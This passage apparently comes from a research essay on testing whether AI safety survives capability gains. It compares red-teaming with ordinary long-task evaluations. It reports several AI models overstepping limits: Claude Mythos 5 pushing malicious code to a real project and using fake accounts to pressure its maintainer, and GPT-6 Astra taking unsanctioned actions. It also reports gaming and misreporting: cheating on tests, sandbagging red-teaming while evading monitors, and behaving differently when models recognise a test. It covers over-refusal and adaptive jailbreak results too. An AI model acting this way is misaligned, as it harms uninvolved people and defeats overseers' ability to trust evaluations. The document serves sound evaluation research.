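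Two cheaper models from the same generation help separate the effect of the new training from that of capability. GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, refused 73.8%. Astra, the most capable, had the best score in all five categories, which fits the view that capability helps a model apply its safety training. But the gap between Astra and Luna is much smaller than the gap between Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 5.8%, so the new training and the choice of prompts together probably explain more of the improvement than capability does. OpenAI adds that Luna's scores may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

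OpenAI and its partners also tested Astra with the outer safeguards on. OpenAI's own red-teamers could see the model's reasoning and the rules behind the safeguards, which real attackers can't. Testers found no material loss of protection against known jailbreaks, but they also found new ones that got the system to help develop software exploits. OpenAI says it has since taken steps against them. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt, found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria.

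SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the protected systems with biological requests and found a much smaller improvement. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% for Astra, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. On OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, the model's refusals of high-risk biology requests rose by more than 90 percentage points. The requests and scoring differed, but a large improvement in the model need not produce an equally large one in the system, especially if the old safeguards already blocked many of the requests that the old model would have answered.

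Developers could settle the question by running the same attacks on the models from before and after a capability gain, with the outer safeguards on and then off. The OpenAI and SecureBio results don't allow this comparison because they come from different requests. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards, so the company could run the same attacks on both. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models, because the companies control the safeguards. They can test an open model by itself, but the most capable commercial systems are closed.

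## Adversarial and ordinary testing compared as survival tests

Developers can test a model by attacking it or by giving it ordinary tasks, with or without its outer safeguards in place. Attacks are better at revealing a partial loss of the model's refusals, while ordinary testing on long, realistic tasks is better at revealing misconduct that no user asked for. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

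### Openly harmful requests

Most commercial models now refuse nearly all openly harmful requests, so their scores on such requests can differ only slightly. For example, the two Gemini models that Fu and colleagues compared scored the same on explicit goals in short prompts, although the newer one was less safe in long prompts.

Changes near the top of the scale also take more requests to detect. Suppose a capability gain doubles the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, from 0.5% to 1%. A tester would need about 4,700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If an attack had raised the starting share to 20% and the gain doubled it to 40%, the tester would need about 80 requests per model.

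Open requests are still a good first check, because they take little effort and the result doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. They also reveal severe damage. Yong and Bach needed no attack to find the damage that reasoning training had done.

Only tests of refusal have the problem that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. On long tasks, some of the most capable models misbehave often enough for ordinary testing to distinguish them easily.

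### Misconduct without an attacker

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR (2026) caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

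METR wanted to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure reliable. Other models cheat too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

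Much of the resistance that FAR.AI measured probably came from Sol's outer safeguards, so Sol is not a clear example of a robust model that still behaves badly. METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

In a more serious case in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the institute was testing its hacking skills. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the project had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had jailbroken the model or asked it to do this. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

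*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, across all the models in that round of testing, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected. The conditions were permissive, since the institute had allowed internet access, switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks and not told the agents to keep off the open internet. It had also set nearly impossible tasks.

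Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In October 2026, the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of this explanation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would do harm.

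After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section forbidding the attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore usually worked, but evidence that someone would get hurt had no visible effect on whether it continued.

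A test that only asked questions would have missed this problem, because Mythos 5 gave the right answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm this. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued the attack in conditions where the models had said it would harm someone. That result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

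To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts, and the classifiers were off.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
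| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

As with attack success rates, a model may score well on these rates because it lacks ability. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations would get further, so some of the increase from GPT-5.5 to Astra may come from greater ability. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were therefore a better warning about its successors than its rate of zero.

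An earlier report from the institute compared the three OpenAI models in more detail. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (September 2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. They found nothing in the prompts that encouraged an attack.

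In ten scenarios that had often led to misconduct in early testing, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, which the older models never did. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. When the instructions also said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Vague instructions probably explain much of Astra's misconduct, but some of it persisted when the instructions were clear.

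In OpenAI's own alignment tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. Both findings could be right, because the institute designed its scenarios to provoke one kind of misconduct.

Even so, Astra is the best evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things. Without outer safeguards, it refused far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts than Sol did. But in the institute's simulations, with the classifiers off, it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders almost five times as often as Sol. Whether the new release seems safer than Sol therefore depends on which test someone runs.

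### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can bias ordinary testing in either direction. A model that suspects someone is checking its alignment may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it assumes nobody would get hurt.

The low attack rates for the newest Claude models may partly be due to better behaviour under observation. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models were much more aware that they were being tested, and they also attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious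 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

The difference matters even for a perfect score. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would normally rule out a true rate above about 1% in these scenarios. But suppose it had recognised the test in 80% of the runs (an invented figure) and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 60 runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they would rule out a true rate above about 5%, not 1%.

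Astra's results may have the opposite bias. In 89% of runs, it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have caused some of its misconduct, but they still find the conduct concerning. One reason for concern is that models can be wrong about being in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic has also described four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

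A lack of visible misconduct is therefore weak evidence by itself. OpenAI added a similar warning to its Astra system card six days after publishing it. METR goes further and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, since they might have learned to hide their faults.

Red-teaming is less distorted than ordinary testing when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises an attack and refuses is doing what its developer wants, and a real attacker would meet the same refusal. The result overstates the model's safety only if the model recognises the tester, perhaps from a well-known list of harmful requests, and is more careful than it would be with a real attacker. Adaptive attacks, unlike a fixed attack set, partly correct for this because the attacker abandons prompts that fail, including any that fail because the model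 has recognised a test. A model could also look less safe than it is if it complies because it takes the attack for a harmless exercise.

Models now do much of the red-teaming, and if the attacking model holds back, the target will seem more robust than it is. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

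### Attacks that change between tests

A survival test needs the same measurement before and after a capability gain. A fixed attack set may not provide one, because developers can train new models against known attacks, and prompts that exposed an old model's weaknesses may miss those of its successor.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how well a defence works. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, which trains models to ignore planted instructions, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set and 96% under adaptive attack. The researchers also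 held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected group of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes detailed knowledge of the defence. They tested each defence separately, and none of the 12 was the full set of protections used by a commercial service. Their results are strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks does little to show that a defence is robust, but they don't show how hard it would be to jailbreak a particular commercial model.

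Adaptive attacks pose a different problem for survival tests, because the attacker develops separate prompts for the old and new models. A change in the success rate could therefore come from the model or from the attacker's luck. Testers can reduce this problem by using the same attacker, with the same budget and information, on both models, and then trying every successful prompt on both. Zaremba and colleagues did something similar when they tested prompts found at one level of thinking against the other levels.

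The invented figures below show why both sets of prompts matter.

| Attack success rate | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts developed against the old model | 60% | 15% |
| Prompts developed against the new model | 20% | 55% |

A tester would report a large improvement in robustness using only the old prompts and a large loss using only the new ones. When each model faces the prompts developed against it, the jailbreak success rate falls only from 60% to 55%, so the new model has different weaknesses but is hardly more robust than the old one.

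A very strong attacker also produces uninformative scores. If attacks succeed almost every time against both models, A(after) can't exceed A(before) by more than a tiny amount, and the new model passes automatically. Testers then have to compare how much effort the attacker needs against each model. Attack methods improve between releases, so testers should run the current attacks on both models rather than rely on the old model's original score.

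### Passing by refusing too much

A model that refuses every request scores perfectly on both harmful requests and jailbreaks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, nearly produced such a model. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost most of its refusals and trained it to refuse harmful requests. To keep it useful, they added about 22,000 general instructions with helpful answers to the training data. For another version, they replaced these with 248 harmless examples worded like the harmful ones.

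| Safety training | Harmful requests not refused, three test sets | School maths problems refused | Harmless questions from an over-refusal test refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–86% | 0% | 17% |
| With general harmless examples | 0–1% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| With similarly worded harmless examples | 2–8% | 1% | 59% |

Training with general examples made the model nearly useless, though a tester who looked only at harmful requests would rank it the safest of the three. Xue and colleagues explain that harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, such as a polite request for help, and that a model can learn to associate this wording with refusal. When they rewrote harmful requests to remove the harm, a model trained only on refusals still refused all of them. The 248 examples fixed much of the problem because they paired similar wording with helpful answers, but the model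 still refused many harmless questions.

A survival test therefore needs a third condition. If R is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, then

R(after) ≤ R(before) + ε.

Testers should measure R both in plain language and in whatever disguise the attack uses, because Zhang and colleagues found that a disguise can make a model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise answer. The result also depends on the tolerance, ε. On SecureBio's figures for harmless requests, the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would pass with a tolerance of five percentage points and fail with a tolerance of three.

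### Can a good model be deceived?

Even a carefully measured loss of robustness might not mean that a model's aims have changed. A model that believes an attacker's false story may still have the aims its developer intended, just as a pharmacist can mistakenly accept a convincing forged prescription without wanting to hurt anyone.

One reply is that attackers deliberately search for unfamiliar situations. A capability gain takes a model into situations that its safety training didn't cover, and nobody can list them all in advance. Attackers may find in days a failure that ordinary use wouldn't reveal for months. If the model's refusals fail in such situations, its safety training covers fewer situations than its abilities do, whatever its aims are.

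The objection is strong when an attack depends on a lie that the model cannot check. It is much weaker for encoded requests and for goals scattered through a long text, which need not contain any false statements. Someone with good judgement who worked out the request would still refuse.

Testers can check whether deception explains a failure by separately asking the model whether the request is harmful. If the model labels it harmful but still complies, a false belief is probably not the main cause. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking fit this pattern because they labelled at least 95% of the harmful requests as unsafe.

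Mythos 5 is a harder case, because it sometimes stated that the maintainer was simulated, though nobody had told it so. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would justify continuing the attack. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish tasks. If they are right, being deceived doesn't excuse the model much, because the deception came from its own training.

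Red-teaming also has limits as a way to test models in unfamiliar situations. Red-teamers mostly look for ways a hostile user could obtain something forbidden. They are less likely to try a long, failing task where the model could succeed by harming a stranger, so even an excellent red team might have missed what Mythos 5 did. Attackers also select the worst cases they can find. A failure that takes thousands of attempts to produce shows that a weakness exists, but not that it will ever matter in everyday use.

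Souly and colleagues combined the strengths of both approaches by selecting the scenarios that most often led Astra to misbehave. They searched for failures as a red team would, but without a hostile user to deceive the model. This kind of search is probably more relevant to Soares's argument, which concerns what a capable system does in new situations and doesn't depend on anyone trying to trick it.

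### Four possible results

A tester who runs both kinds of test on a model before and after a capability gain can get four results.

| Ordinary behaviour | Resistance to attack | What it implies | Approximate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Safety kept up in the situations tested, perhaps because the developer renewed the training | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, on explicit and inferred goals |
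| Kept | Lost | Refusals still cover familiar requests but not everything the model can now do, so the main danger is misuse | Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, on short explicit requests and on inferred goals in long texts |
| Lost | Kept | The model resists hostile users but breaks rules in pursuit of its task, so the danger grows with its autonomy | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, in the institute's simulations and on OpenAI's jailbreak prompts |
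| Lost | Lost | The capability gain damaged safety behaviour broadly | Open models after reasoning training without safety examples |

The examples are imperfect. Fu and colleagues tested how the GPT and Gemini models answered harmful requests but not how they behaved on long tasks. Yong and Bach didn't attack the open models, though a model that gives unsafe answers to 60% or more of harmful requests asked openly has little resistance for an attack to remove.

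If a model still behaves safely in ordinary use but resists fewer jailbreaks, the developer should find out whether it has become more willing to comply or only understands more of the attacks. The conditional refusal rate can help distinguish the two. Ordinary misconduct in a model that resists attacks is harder to deal with, because more jailbreak training may not reduce it. Filters that look for hostile users could also miss it, since the user has done nothing wrong.

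### A combined protocol

A developer could combine the tests as follows:

1. Save the model before the capability gain, immediately after it, and again after any renewed safety training. Run every test on all three versions, and choose each ε in advance.
2. Give each version the same openly harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones. Use the same judge throughout, and check its decisions against human labels. On one set of answers, Mu found that the best of six automated judges disagreed with human labels 4.8% of the time and another disagreed 14.5% of the time.
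3. Give each version long, realistic tasks without an attacker, including some that it probably can't complete within the rules. Record its reasons for stopping as well as its actions, and ask separately whether those actions would do harm. Report the runs in which it recognised a test separately from the rest.
4. Attack each version with a fixed set of prompts and with new adaptive attacks on equal budgets, then try every successful prompt on all three versions. Send harmless requests in the same disguises to measure understanding and over-refusal.
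5. Run the tests with the outer safeguards off, then repeat them with the safeguards on.

Realistic tasks are probably the hardest part to build, though *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use.

Testing the version saved immediately after the capability gain gives the best evidence of whether the old safety training carried over. If that version fails and the final version passes, safety behaviour depended on the renewed safety training, and the developer should expect to need more of it after the next gain. Outside testers can run most of these tests on public releases, but only the developer can provide the intermediate version.
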